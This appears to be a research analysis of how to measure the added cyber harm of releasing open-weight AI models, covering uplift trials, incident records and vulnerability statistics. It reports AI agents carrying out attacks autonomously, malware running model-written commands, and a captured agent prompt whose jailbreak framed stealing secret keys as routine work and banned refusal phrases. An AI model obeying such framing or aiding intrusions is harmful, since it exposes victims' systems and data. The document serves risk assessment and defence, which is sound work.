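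Among participants who completed a challenge, novices with a model finished 2.2 times as fast as novices without one, and technical participants with a model finished 1.4 times as fast as those without. These differences were not significant either. Comparing only finishers also weakens the benefit of random assignment, because a model may let slower people finish and so enter the comparison.

Safeguards led to refusals for half of the participants with AI access, and 40% of those refused needed three or more follow-up requests. An open-weight model with its refusals removed would have avoided this delay, but the trial does not show how much further these participants would have got.

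The move from chatbots to agents probably explains much of the difference between RAND's results and Yu's. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave RAND's challenges to Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20, from instructions that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. Participants in the original trial were allowed eight hours.

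In an earlier Meta study of the open-weight model Llama 3 405B (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024, *CYBERSECEVAL 3*), 62 Meta employees attempted one hacking challenge with search engines and then a similar one with the model. Novices completed 22% more stages with the model and security experts completed 6% fewer, but neither change was statistically significant. Everyone used the model second, so practice could have raised the second score, or tiredness could have lowered it. Randomizing the order would have separated these effects from the model's.

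Other developers of open-weight models had published less. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed no human trial for DeepSeek or Zhipu, now called Z.AI.

### Adding a group with a guarded closed model

Both randomised cyber trials compared people who had a model with people who had none. But attackers can already use closed models, so the effect of an open release is the help it gives beyond what those models provide. Measuring this effect requires at least three groups: one with no model, one with a closed model with its safeguards in place, and one with an open-weight model whose safeguards the researchers have removed.

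Suppose 20% of participants complete an attack with no model, 45% with the guarded closed model and 50% with the unguarded open one. The open model's uplift is 30 percentage points over no model but only 5 over the closed model. A trial comparing only the open model with no model would show the 30-point uplift, which a reader could easily mistake for the effect of releasing the weights.

Subtracting one trial's result from another's cannot replace the third group. Yu and colleagues found 50 points of uplift with DeepSeek's model, and RAND found 18 points for novices with closed models. The 32-point difference is not meaningful, because the trials also differed in their participants, tasks and definitions of success.

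The 5 points in the example combine differences in capability and in safeguards. Adding a group that uses the closed model with its safeguards off would separate the two. The developer would have to supply that version. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic supplied such a version of Claude for a trial on planning to acquire bioweapons.

Attackers can also keep using closed models when an open one appears. A more realistic trial would let the open-model group use the closed model too, so that they could do most of the work with the stronger closed model and switch to the open one when it refused. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations, notes that people may do better with several models because they can use one to check another's work. If older open-weight models are already available, the comparison group should have those as well. If having them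 raised that group's success rate from 45% to 47%, the new release would add 3 points instead of 5.

The difficulty is that small differences require very large trials. Let p₁ and p₂ be the true success rates in two groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs approximately

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Because the difference is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of people needed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims, which raises the multiplier from 7.84 to about 13.3.

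| Comparison | Difference | People per group at the 5% level | People per group at the 0.5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open model and no model (50% and 20%) | 30 points | 36 | 61 |
| Closed model and no model (45% and 20%) | 25 points | 52 | 87 |
| Open model and closed model (50% and 45%) | 5 points | 1,560 | 2,650 |

At the $150 that Yu and colleagues paid each participant, fees alone for the 3,120 people in the last comparison would cost about $470,000, even at the 5% level. A trial with 40 people in each group would probably detect that the open model was better than no model. But if it found success rates of 45% with the closed model and 50% with the open model, the 95% interval for the difference would run from −17 to +27 points. The researchers could correctly report no significant uplift over the closed model, although the open model might add nothing or might raise the success rate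 by more than half.

Researchers can recruit fewer people if they ask a less precise question. If the true difference is 5 points, a trial with about 390 people per group would have an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of more than 15 points. That might be enough to decide on release if the developer had agreed in advance that an increase of up to 15 points was acceptable.

Each participant could instead attempt one task with each model, in random order. If a quarter of people would succeed with only one of the two models, the trial would need about 780 people rather than 3,120. This design needs two equally difficult tasks, and what people learn from the first model may still help them with the second.

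### Choosing a task of the right difficulty

Two biology trials published in 2026 show how much the task can affect the result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

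Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 novices work in a real laboratory for eight weeks. The main outcome was completing three linked tasks. With models, 5.2% of participants did so, compared with 6.6% with only the internet, and the difference was not significant. The developers' safety classifiers were off, so blocking by classifiers does not explain the lack of improvement.

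Hacking needs no laboratory skills, so computer-based tasks may be a better guide to real-world ability in hacking than in biology. But an intrusion also involves many interdependent steps, and someone who correctly answers questions about each step may still fail to complete the attack.

The laboratory trial also had too few successes to measure the effect precisely, since only nine of the 153 people reached the main outcome. Detecting even a doubling of the success rate, from 5% to 10%, would have required about 430 people per group, and each group had 76 or 77. Hong and colleagues learned more by recording partial progress. For 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, the share of participants who completed the step was larger in the group with models than in the group without.

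RAND's harder attacks had the same problem, because almost nobody completed them. Newer agents can cause the opposite problem. If both an open-weight and a closed agent can solve every challenge in an hour, both groups will score close to 100% and the trial will show no difference, even if one agent is far better at real attacks. Researchers therefore need to test the challenges' difficulty with each model beforehand and count completed steps as well as completed attacks.

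### From volunteers to real attackers

People who volunteer for a trial may differ from criminals in skill, motive and experience with AI. In a survey of 167 people with penetration-testing experience, Yu and colleagues found that 95% had used language models for that work in the past year. A control group without any model is therefore a poor guide to how such people work now, and some of its members may do worse than usual because they have lost a familiar tool.

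Novices may instead get less help from a model than it could provide. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outperformed novices who used them. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a live hacking contest in which autonomous agents beat most human teams and came second overall. The *STREAM* standard reports that most of the experts interviewed wanted participants in trials of a model's maximum danger to have AI training or experience. Training makes sense for estimating what a determined attacker could do, but it would exaggerate the immediate gain for a typical beginner. Adding a group in which the model works alone would show how much the results depend on the user.

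The time limit also affects the result. Someone who failed to break in by hand in eight hours might have succeeded on the third day, so the model might only have sped up the break-in. The 50-point gap in Yu's trial therefore applies only to an eight-hour limit, just as an excess fraction applies only to a stated period. Reporting the share of each group that had succeeded after each hour would show whether the gap was growing or shrinking.

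Real networks may also have people defending them. Yu's simulated network had firewalls, but the paper describes no staff watching for intruders. The assisted participants made 505 attempts on targets outside the permitted area, most of them by four people, while the control group made 8. On a monitored network, that much activity could set off alarms, so a model might help attackers find more weaknesses but also make them easier to catch. Sperisen and colleagues recommend tests with active defenders, who may have AI help of their own, but acknowledge that these tests are much more expensive and depend on the defenders' skill.

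Trials also go out of date quickly. RAND published its results in May 2026, four months after the trial ended, and reported four weeks later that newer agents could solve every challenge. AISI estimated that open-weight models lag closed models by four to seven months, so they may have caught up with the closed models in a trial by the time its results appear. RAND's weak results for the closed models of 2025 therefore offer little reassurance about the open-weight models of late 2026.

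Even an accurate, current measure of uplift would not be enough to calculate the number of additional attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* treats the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they do as separate quantities. A trial mainly measures the chance of success. It can also measure how long an attack takes, and a criminal who needs half as long for each attempt could make twice as many. But a trial can't show how many people would take up hacking because a model had made it easy, since the researchers recruit the participants and pay them to try.

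## Incident records and threat reports

Records of real attacks show how criminals and spies used models. To help estimate the harm that open weights add, a record has to identify the attacker's model, so that an analyst can check whether its weights were public. Few records do this, because the creators of the main databases had other purposes.

### What the public databases contain

| Database | What an entry describes | Where an attacker's model could appear |
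|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit | Harm involving an AI system, compiled largely from news reports | Among the alleged developers, deployers and systems |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | News coverage of an AI incident, which software collects and sorts | In the text of the articles |
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing scheme | An attack on an AI system, or a failure of one, which organisations report in confidence | In the description, although the AI is usually the target |
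| VERIS, Verizon's vocabulary for describing breaches | Who acted, what they did, and what they affected and how | In free-text notes |
| CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue | A software flaw that attackers have used | No field; the only detail about attackers is whether ransomware groups used the flaw |

None of the five has a standard field for whether an attacker's model had public weights. An analyst who knows the model can look that up, but not from a news article that mentions only "AI".

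VERIS and the CISA catalogue cover ordinary attacks much better than the AI databases. Investigators can use VERIS to record that a criminal exploited a web application and stole customer data, but not which model, if any, wrote the exploit. The CISA catalogue lists flaws rather than attacks, so each flaw has one entry regardless of how many intrusions it led to.

### What companies publish

Threat reports from companies contain more detail. AI developers describe misuse of their own services, and security companies describe what they find on the computers of victims and attackers.

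*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches each account's activity to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, and records 13,873 observations, or about 17 per account. An observation means that someone used Claude for a technique, whether or not an attack succeeded.

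Two thirds of the accounts used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 of the 832 used it to move from machine to machine inside a network. Attackers may seldom want help at that stage, or they may switch to another model, which Anthropic could not observe. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, although Guru and colleagues say better detection may have contributed. They chose these accounts from a larger set of banned accounts because the evidence on them was detailed enough to classify, so the percentages don't describe all misuse of Claude.

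Verizon's 2026 breach report, a leading general source on breaches, includes some of these results, so part of its evidence about AI comes from the developer of a closed model.

The May edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a regular series from Google's Threat Intelligence Group, draws on misuse of Gemini, the company's closed model, and on investigations at organisations that attackers had broken into. Because of those investigations, the series can cover open-weight models, which Anthropic's account data cannot. Google also has a commercial interest in this subject, and *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) combines a warning about automated attacks with promotion of a Google defence product that runs on Gemini.

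### Attacks that used open-weight models

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes the first malware the company saw querying a language model during a live operation. APT28, a hacking group backed by Russia's government, used it against Ukraine in June 2025. Google calls the malware PROMPTSTEAL, and Ukraine's computer emergency team calls it LAMEHUG. It was disguised as an image generator and sent requests in the background to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba. One request was for Windows commands to collect information about the computer and its network, and another was for commands to copy the user's documents into a folder. The malware ran the commands it received without checking them and sent the results to the attackers.

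Qwen probably added little to this theft. Attackers normally write such commands into the malware itself, and many other models could have supplied them. The attackers also used Qwen through Hugging Face's hosted service, probably with stolen access tokens, so a provider could have cut them off even though the model was open-weight.

A case from 2026 depended on having the weights. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley's AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals* recounts Google's findings on UNC6508, a group that attacks American research institutions in line with Chinese state interests. The group ran an open-weight model inside its victims' cloud accounts, so the victims supplied the computing power and no AI company had a log of the requests. An attacker can't install a closed model this way without stealing its weights. But Gizmodo doesn't describe what the model contributed to the break-ins,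 so the case doesn't show how much harm this advantage caused.

Attackers can also use a victim's closed models. The news site SecurityBrief reports that in one intrusion Google investigated, the attacker used an exposed access token to enter a company's cloud, switched on its AI services and requested more graphics hardware.

Several attacks in autumn 2026 involved ARTEX, a free, open-source penetration-testing tool developed in China. ARTEX coordinates a group of agents, and its operator chooses the language model that drives them. An ARTEX attack should therefore be counted as misuse of open weights only if the operator chose an open-weight model.

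Vehent (2026), in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*, describes a hacking campaign that led seven South Korean financial institutions to disclose breaches. The attacker found services that returned sensitive data to anyone who supplied a valid identifier, then tried identifiers in bulk. CrowdStrike identified the attacker's AI tool from configuration files and session histories on the attacker's servers. The main model was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 in support. AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026) reports that the suspect, who may be a 26-year-old in Guangdong, also used Anthropic's closed Claude Code.

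Vehent treats the case as a warning that bans don't work against attackers who run their own models. That is true in general, but the use of a DeepSeek model doesn't establish where it ran, because DeepSeek both publishes weights and sells hosted access. Testers have reported security flaws of this kind for twenty years, and a simple script can try identifiers in bulk. The agents probably saved the attacker time finding the weak services, but he also had a closed agent, so the evidence doesn't show that the breaches depended on open weights.

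A larger campaign combined models in a similar way. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports that a group it links to China used ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) says the group targeted more than 200 organisations. CrowdStrike says the group compromised two foreign ministries in Latin America and an interior ministry in the Middle East, and probably a third foreign ministry. In the reports it reviewed, Bot Mutiny found no public confirmation of this from a government or victim.

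A database could record this campaign as one attacker, three or four compromised ministries, or more than 200 targets. The Korean campaign could count as one or seven. A ratio of 200 targets of an open-weight attack to 832 banned Claude accounts would be meaningless, because targets and accounts are different units.

*Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) reports an earlier case, from July 2026, in which a Chinese-speaking attacker used DeepSeek's models to direct attacks on Asian organisations. This case also counts as an attack with open-weight models, but it should be classed as an attack with privately run models only if investigators establish that the attacker ran them privately.

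### An agent that hijacks other people's models

*Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an agent that uses whatever unprotected AI model it can find on the internet. Symantec, a security company, captured the agent's instructions in summer 2026 with a honeypot, a decoy that imitated an unprotected AI service. The operators sent the decoy their entire working prompt, expecting a real model to carry it out.

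The prompt told the model to scan for targets, exploit common web software, steal databases and passwords, and install programs that mine cryptocurrency. It allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval and came with about 74 tools. Part of it was a jailbreak that described reading secret keys as ordinary development work and banned phrases such as "I can't".

The agent looks for servers on which organisations run their own models, which are likely to be open-weight, and for gateways to paid commercial accounts, so it can't be classed as using only open or only closed models. Symantec recorded the instructions but did not run them, so the capture proves that somebody tried to use a hijacked model in the wild, but not that a model completed an attack. The honeypot also received more than 127,000 outside requests, but this is not a count of AI-run attacks because most were reconnaissance,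 attempts with stolen keys or searches for exposed files.

### Prototypes and misleading labels

Some of the best-known examples of AI malware have no victims. Google's 2025 report classifies each program as experimental or observed in operations. It lists PROMPTSTEAL as observed in operations and PROMPTLOCK, ransomware that uses a model to write its scripts as it runs, as experimental. The security company ESET had announced PROMPTLOCK in August 2025 as the first known AI-powered ransomware, but it turned out to be a New York University research prototype that used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. A database based on the early coverage would have recorded an open-weight attack that never happened.

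Criminals' advertising can mislead in the same way. The February edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) examines Xanthorox, a service whose sellers claimed to have an independent model. Google found that it relied on commercial models with their safeguards bypassed. Anyone who believed the sellers would have counted the service's customers as users of a private model, even though providers could have detected and banned the accounts behind it.

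Even good forensic evidence may show only that some model was involved. When Google found an AI-built exploit for two-factor login in May 2026, it inferred AI use from the code's textbook style, its many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. Google did not believe the model was Gemini, but these clues did not show which model it was.

### An open-weight model on the defending side

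In July 2026, Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help contain an attack that originated with a closed OpenAI model. An incident database would normally record the closed model as the cause of harm and might not mention GLM-5.2 at all, because these databases don't collect prevented harms.

The case is a good reason not to assume that closed models are safe, but it doesn't show that open weights reduce harm overall, and one case isn't enough to estimate a prevented fraction. Hugging Face might have contained the attack equally well with an older open-weight model, or with a closed model that would analyse a live attack.

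### Why counts favour one side

A provider can search its logs for misuse, link related accounts and publish what it finds, but nobody has such logs for a model run on private hardware. Vehent lists several successes against AI misuse since 2024, including OpenAI's disruption of more than forty malicious networks, and notes that each depended on the attacker being a provider's customer.

Suppose 600 attackers use closed models and 400 run open-weight models privately. Providers catch 30% of the first group, or 180 people. Investigators identify the model used by 2% of the second group, or 8 people. Closed models then account for 96% of known cases, although only 60% of the attackers used them.

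Correcting the 96% requires knowing how often cases in each group come to light, which can't be determined from the published record. If investigators identified only 0.2% of private use, the same 8 cases would imply 4,000 attackers with open-weight models, and the true closed share would be 13%.

Incident records also miss attacks that have not been made public. Gizmodo mentions an autonomous attack by OpenAI's agents that became public in September 2026, although OpenAI had reportedly known about it for some time. Even for closed models, outsiders learn mainly what the provider discloses or somebody leaks.

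Researchers can occasionally observe private use when careless attackers leave their systems exposed. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) found 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX, of which 1,608 were live and open to the public internet. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports a later count of 8,427 control panels, most of which first appeared after ARTEX was removed from GitHub. These are counts of internet addresses, not attackers. One person can use several addresses, and some may belong to legitimate testers. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports a separate count of more than 1,400 exposed copies, at least a tenth of which were running alongside other malicious tools.

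### Comparing successful attacks with failed ones

Epidemiologists often face incomplete records, and one of their methods, the case–control study, could help here. It compares people who have a disease (cases) with similar people who don't (controls) to see how many in each group were exposed to a suspected cause. For attacks, the cases could be successful intrusions and the controls failed attempts. The odds ratio is the odds that a case involved an open-weight model divided by the odds that a control did. If only a small share of attempts succeed, this ratio approximates the relative risk.

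This method can work with an incomplete list of attacks, but investigators must recognise the model equally well in cases and controls. This assumption is the most likely to fail, because a firm that has lost its customer records may pay for weeks of forensic work, while a firm that blocked an attempt may keep one line in a log.

Suppose attackers used an open-weight model in 60 of 200 successful intrusions and 60 of 200 failed attempts, so the true odds ratio is 1. Investigators recognise the model in 40 of the successful intrusions but only 20 of the failed attempts, and they record all other cases as "no open-weight model". The odds ratio becomes (40/160)/(20/180), or 2.25, so the model appears to more than double the odds of success only because investigators detected it more often in successful intrusions.

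In *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, Otto (2026) reports Google's view that the AI tools used in such attacks sacrifice stealth for speed and leave noisy traces. Defenders may therefore notice failed attacks by AI agents more often than failed attacks by people.

Attackers who use no AI may also be hard to find. John Hultquist, Google's chief analyst, told ITPro that every attacker probably uses it in some capacity (*We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*). Comparing attackers who use open-weight models with those who use closed models with safeguards would avoid this problem.

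### Using only incidents investigated in the same way

An analyst can avoid some of this bias by discarding cases from providers' logs and keeping only incidents that investigators examined by one standard procedure. The most useful incidents would be those where investigators recovered the attacker's own configuration files, as CrowdStrike did in South Korea. Such a file can list both open-weight and closed models, so neither kind is harder to detect.

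If investigators recovered files from 50 incidents and found an open-weight model in 30, the exposed share of cases, p_c, would be 60%. The case-based formula for the attributable fraction uses p_c and a relative risk, which these 50 incidents alone can't provide.

This estimate relies on the weak assumption that the 50 incidents resemble all the others. Attackers who leave their files on an open server are probably less careful than average, and they may prefer different models. If there were 1,000 incidents in total and attackers used an open-weight model in only 20% of the other 950, the true share would be 22%. If the most careful groups run everything privately, the true share could instead be higher than the 50 incidents suggest. Investigators could test the assumption by applying the same procedure to a random sample of incidents, including ones that looked ordinary.

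### Estimating missing cases from two lists

The overlap between two incomplete lists can indicate how many cases both have missed. Suppose one organisation records 60 attacks with open-weight models, another records 40, and 12 attacks are on both lists. The first organisation found 12 of the second's 40 cases, or 30%. If it found 30% of all cases, its 60 cases imply a total of 200:

estimated total = (60 × 40) / 12 = 200

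Together, the two lists contain 88 different attacks, so the estimate implies that 112 are missing from both. Because only 12 attacks appear in both lists, chance alone gives a rough 95% range of 120 to 265 for the total number of attacks.

The calculation assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make an attack more likely to appear on the other. This is the assumption most likely to fail, because researchers read one another's reports and notice the same dramatic attacks. If the true total were 400, independent lists of this size would share about 6 cases. If publicity raised the overlap to 12, the estimate would fall to 200.

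Attacks that neither organisation could detect are a more serious problem. If another 300 attackers used models on private hardware and left no evidence, the two lists and their overlap would stay the same, and so would the estimate of 200. A provider's ban list can't be one of the two lists for estimating private use, because it can't record that use. Similarly, two scans for exposed ARTEX panels would both miss any panel behind a password or on a closed network.

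Dependence between lists can also inflate the estimate. Suppose a provider bans many attackers before they reach a victim, while a security company records only attacks that reached a victim. The lists would then share few cases even if each covered its own kind of case well. With an overlap of 3 instead of 12, the formula would give 800.

Epidemiologists reduce these errors by adding a third list and modelling how the lists depend on one another, or by making separate estimates for groups of similar cases. Researchers could do this for attacks if organisations shared enough detail to match incidents across lists. Public reports often omit the victim's name, and one attacker can have several names, so even counting the overlap may be difficult.

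### The minimum record

An estimate of marginal harm needs at least four facts about each incident: the model, the access route, the task the model performed, and any evidence that another tool would have sufficed. If investigators didn't record these facts, better statistics can't recover them. The table shows which of them were recorded for two of the documented cases.

| Field | What investigators should record | PROMPTSTEAL | South Korean campaign |
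|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, and how they identified it | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, from a script inside the malware | Mainly DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with other models in support |
| Access route | Developer's service, another host, private hardware or a victim's system | Hugging Face's hosted service, probably with stolen tokens | The model's name does not settle it |
| Task | What the model did, and what people or older tools did | Wrote commands to collect system details and documents | Drove agents that attacked services exposing customer data |
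| Substitute | What else could have done the job, and at what extra cost or delay | Commands written into the malware in advance | Claude Code, which the suspect also used, or possibly a simple script |

An analyst can tell whether the weights were public from the exact model version and the date. Incident records need a separate field for the access route because it determines whether anybody could have intervened. Investigators should mark unknown entries as unknown, because a later analyst may read a blank as "no AI" and put unidentified open-weight cases in the comparison group.

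The substitute, meaning what the attacker would have used without the open-weight model, is the hardest field to fill in and the most important for estimating marginal harm. The best evidence that open weights added harm would be a session history in which a closed model refused a task, the attacker switched to an open-weight model, and the attack then succeeded. If the history shows the attacker moving freely between closed and open-weight models, the open weights probably mattered less.

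Where no such history exists, investigators could repeat the recorded task with a guarded closed model and with an open-weight model that was available before the release. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the agents' work in the Vapor Panda campaign, which could be used for such a test. The comparison should use the versions and safeguards in force on the date of the attack, because a closed model that refuses the task today might have helped with it then.

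## Attack and vulnerability counts before and after a release

Few incident records identify the attacker's model, but an analyst can still look for a release's effect by counting all attacks, or all published vulnerabilities, before and after the release and asking whether the later counts are higher than they would have been without it. GLM-5.3 is a good test case because serious vulnerability disclosures surged within two months of its release.

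### GLM-5.3 and "Black October"

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and, Axios reported, planned to hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the model's safeguards. That period ended on 28 August, and the weights were public by the end of the month, so in monthly data August is a transitional month and September is the first full month of exposure. *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (Blanco, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that several developers published copies with the refusals removed within days.

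"Black October" is a popular name for the run of disclosures and break-ins that followed. The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) lists PHP2Shell (a pair of critical flaws in the language behind many websites), a critical flaw in the software-development platform GitLab, and breaches of cloud and certificate services. These events had little in common. In one of them, attackers tampered with a backup program's update servers between April and July, before Z.AI announced GLM-5.3.

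Kedrosky (2026), in *The Hackening Has Begun*, calculated on 24 October that 5.2% of all critical vulnerabilities ever reported had come out that month. He also found that roughly half of the total had come out in 2026, an average of about 5% a month, so the October figure does not show a sudden break. If the last week of October continued at the same pace, the month would end about 30% above that average.

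### What each side predicted

On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased the capabilities available to malicious actors, but that defenders could benefit too. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had warned about open-weight models with such skills on 17 August, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Anthropic's conclusion about attackers' capabilities implies more attacks that depend on advanced exploits, but it includes no forecast of how many or by when.

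Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, replied on 6 October that, more than a month after the release, there was little public evidence of any change. He wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of its Mythos model in April. He expected a clear increase in incidents, but more like an acceleration than a step change. According to him, his opponents had made a falsifiable prediction that current open-weight models would cause unprecedented harm by crippling computer infrastructure. Blanco notes that Lambert also admitted he had much to learn about cybersecurity and thought the real answer would take years.

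In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, written after the October disclosures, Lambert (2026) largely stood by this argument but said he was nervous about it. He was no longer sure "fine" was the right word for what he now expected to be an expensive change in how the industry works with software. He also gave more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability. He quotes the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had gone further, saying in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". On 30 October, Lambert thought the chaos had so far been limited to organisations running large digital products.

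The parties to this dispute have a stake in it. Anthropic and OpenAI sell closed models, and *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, an essay in favour of open weights, accuses such companies of stepping up their lobbying against open-weight competitors. Z.AI, which wants people to use its model, argues that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, Baptista and Chen report. Lambert works on open models, and in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* (2026) he promoted a paper on open training methods and paid subscriptions to his newsletter.

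Events since the release have not settled how much harm it added. According to Blanco, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, though CrowdStrike found that the model played a supporting role in the South Korean banking campaign. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes an AI-assisted attack, but "AI-assisted" could refer to an open or a closed model. The same site's *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026) describes attackers who used Anthropic's closed coding agent.

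Anthropic and Lambert also disagree less than their language suggests, because both expect more incidents. Neither said how many more, so if incidents rose 20%, Anthropic could cite the greater harm and Lambert the absence of a disaster. A fair test would need them to agree in advance on what to count, for how long, and how large a rise would prove one of them wrong.

### Why more disclosures prove little

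Vulnerability disclosures rose sharply after the release. *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026), an analysis from Cisco's security research unit Talos, counted just over 70,000 CVEs for 2026 by the end of September. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the total had passed 100,000 by 18 November. That is an increase of about 30,000 in seven weeks, or more than 18,000 a month.

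Vulnerability disclosures had already doubled before attackers could download GLM-5.3. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google counted 5,045 in January and 10,740 in August. Closed models were also finding many flaws that year. Defenders found more than 10,000 with Mythos Preview, and an OpenAI system built exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) attributes much of the surge to leading models searching through decades of old code. Microsoft published 975 advisories in September and 1,415 in October, compared with about 100 a month before June.

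Some of the increase has causes other than AI's ability to find flaws. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) points to organisations clearing backlogs of unpublished CVEs, growth in GitHub's advisories, and new scrutiny of neglected open-source projects. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that some researchers now publish a flaw at once instead of giving the software's maker the customary 90 days to fix it. If researchers who find 1,000 flaws a month all stopped waiting, about 3,000 flaws would be published early, even though the rate of discovery hadn't changed.

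More disclosures can also mean less harm, because a published flaw usually comes with a fix. Z.AI said in August that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. If GLM-5.3 helps volunteers find and repair more flaws, the release will raise the number of disclosures while making software safer. But a fix protects only those who install it. Greig describes a flaw in BeyondTrust's software that an AI research agent discovered. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more had joined within a week.

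Counts of exploited flaws are a closer measure of harm than counts of all reported flaws, and they have grown more slowly. By Dontje's count, attackers had exploited three of Microsoft's 975 September flaws. Rosendahl found that CVEs were up 105% on the previous year by the end of September, while additions to CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws were up 37%. Those additions had risen 30% the year before. Talos would gain from alarm because it recommends Cisco products to protect systems that await a fix, so its calm reading is more believable.

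The recent rise was faster than the 37% suggests. Cisco Talos' *The Q1 Vulnerability Pulse* (2026) reports that additions were roughly level with 2025 in the first quarter, and its *Don't swing at everything* (2026) reports that they were 13% higher over the first half of the year. If the 2025 additions were spread evenly over the year, these figures imply that the third quarter of 2026 was about 85% above the third quarter of 2025. This fits the view that open-weight models are helping attackers, but GLM-5.3's weights were available for only about one month of that quarter. Google counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate had already risen by two thirds before the release could have had much effect.

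### Extending the earlier trend

An interrupted time series projects the trend from before an event and measures how far the later counts depart from it. In its simplest form, the equation is

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Aₜ + β₃(t − T)Aₜ + εₜ

Here Yₜ is the count in month t, T is the month of the release, and Aₜ is 0 before the release and 1 afterwards. β₀ and β₁ are the level and trend before the release, β₂ is the jump at the release, β₃ is the change in monthly growth after it, and εₜ is random variation. Lambert's "acceleration" would appear as a positive β₃ with a small β₂, and a step change would appear as a large β₂.

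Google's figures allow a rough version of this calculation. Extending the straight-line trend from January to August, a rise of about 814 disclosures a month, gives a forecast of about 20,000 disclosures between 1 October and 18 November. The actual number was about 30,000, an excess of 10,000. Assuming constant monthly percentage growth instead gives a forecast of about 22,000 and an excess of 8,000. It would be careless to attribute either excess to GLM-5.3.

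That would be a mistake, because the equation treats every change after August as an effect of the release, including Microsoft's very large October update. The straight-line trend is also doubtful. Dontje expects AI-found flaws to follow the pattern of format string flaws, which researchers recognised as a type in 2000. Discoveries of format string flaws rose until 2005 and then declined. If disclosures fall once the models have searched the old code, a straight-line trend could make it look as if GLM-5.3 had prevented vulnerabilities.

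The other difficulty is that several models were released close together in 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 arrived in April, the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June, Kimi K3 in July, GLM-5.3 at the end of August, and Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Estimating a jump and a change in growth at each of these five dates would require 12 coefficients, including the original level and trend, but January to November provides only 11 monthly counts. Weekly counts would supply more data, but the effects of releases a few weeks apart would still be hard to separate.

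### Comparing software the model handles well and badly

The difference-in-differences method uses a comparison group that went through the same months but had less exposure to the release. The estimate is

effect = (E₂ − E₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

E₁ and E₂ are the exposed group's counts before and after the release, and C₁ and C₂ are the comparison group's. Anything that raises both groups' counts by the same amount cancels out.

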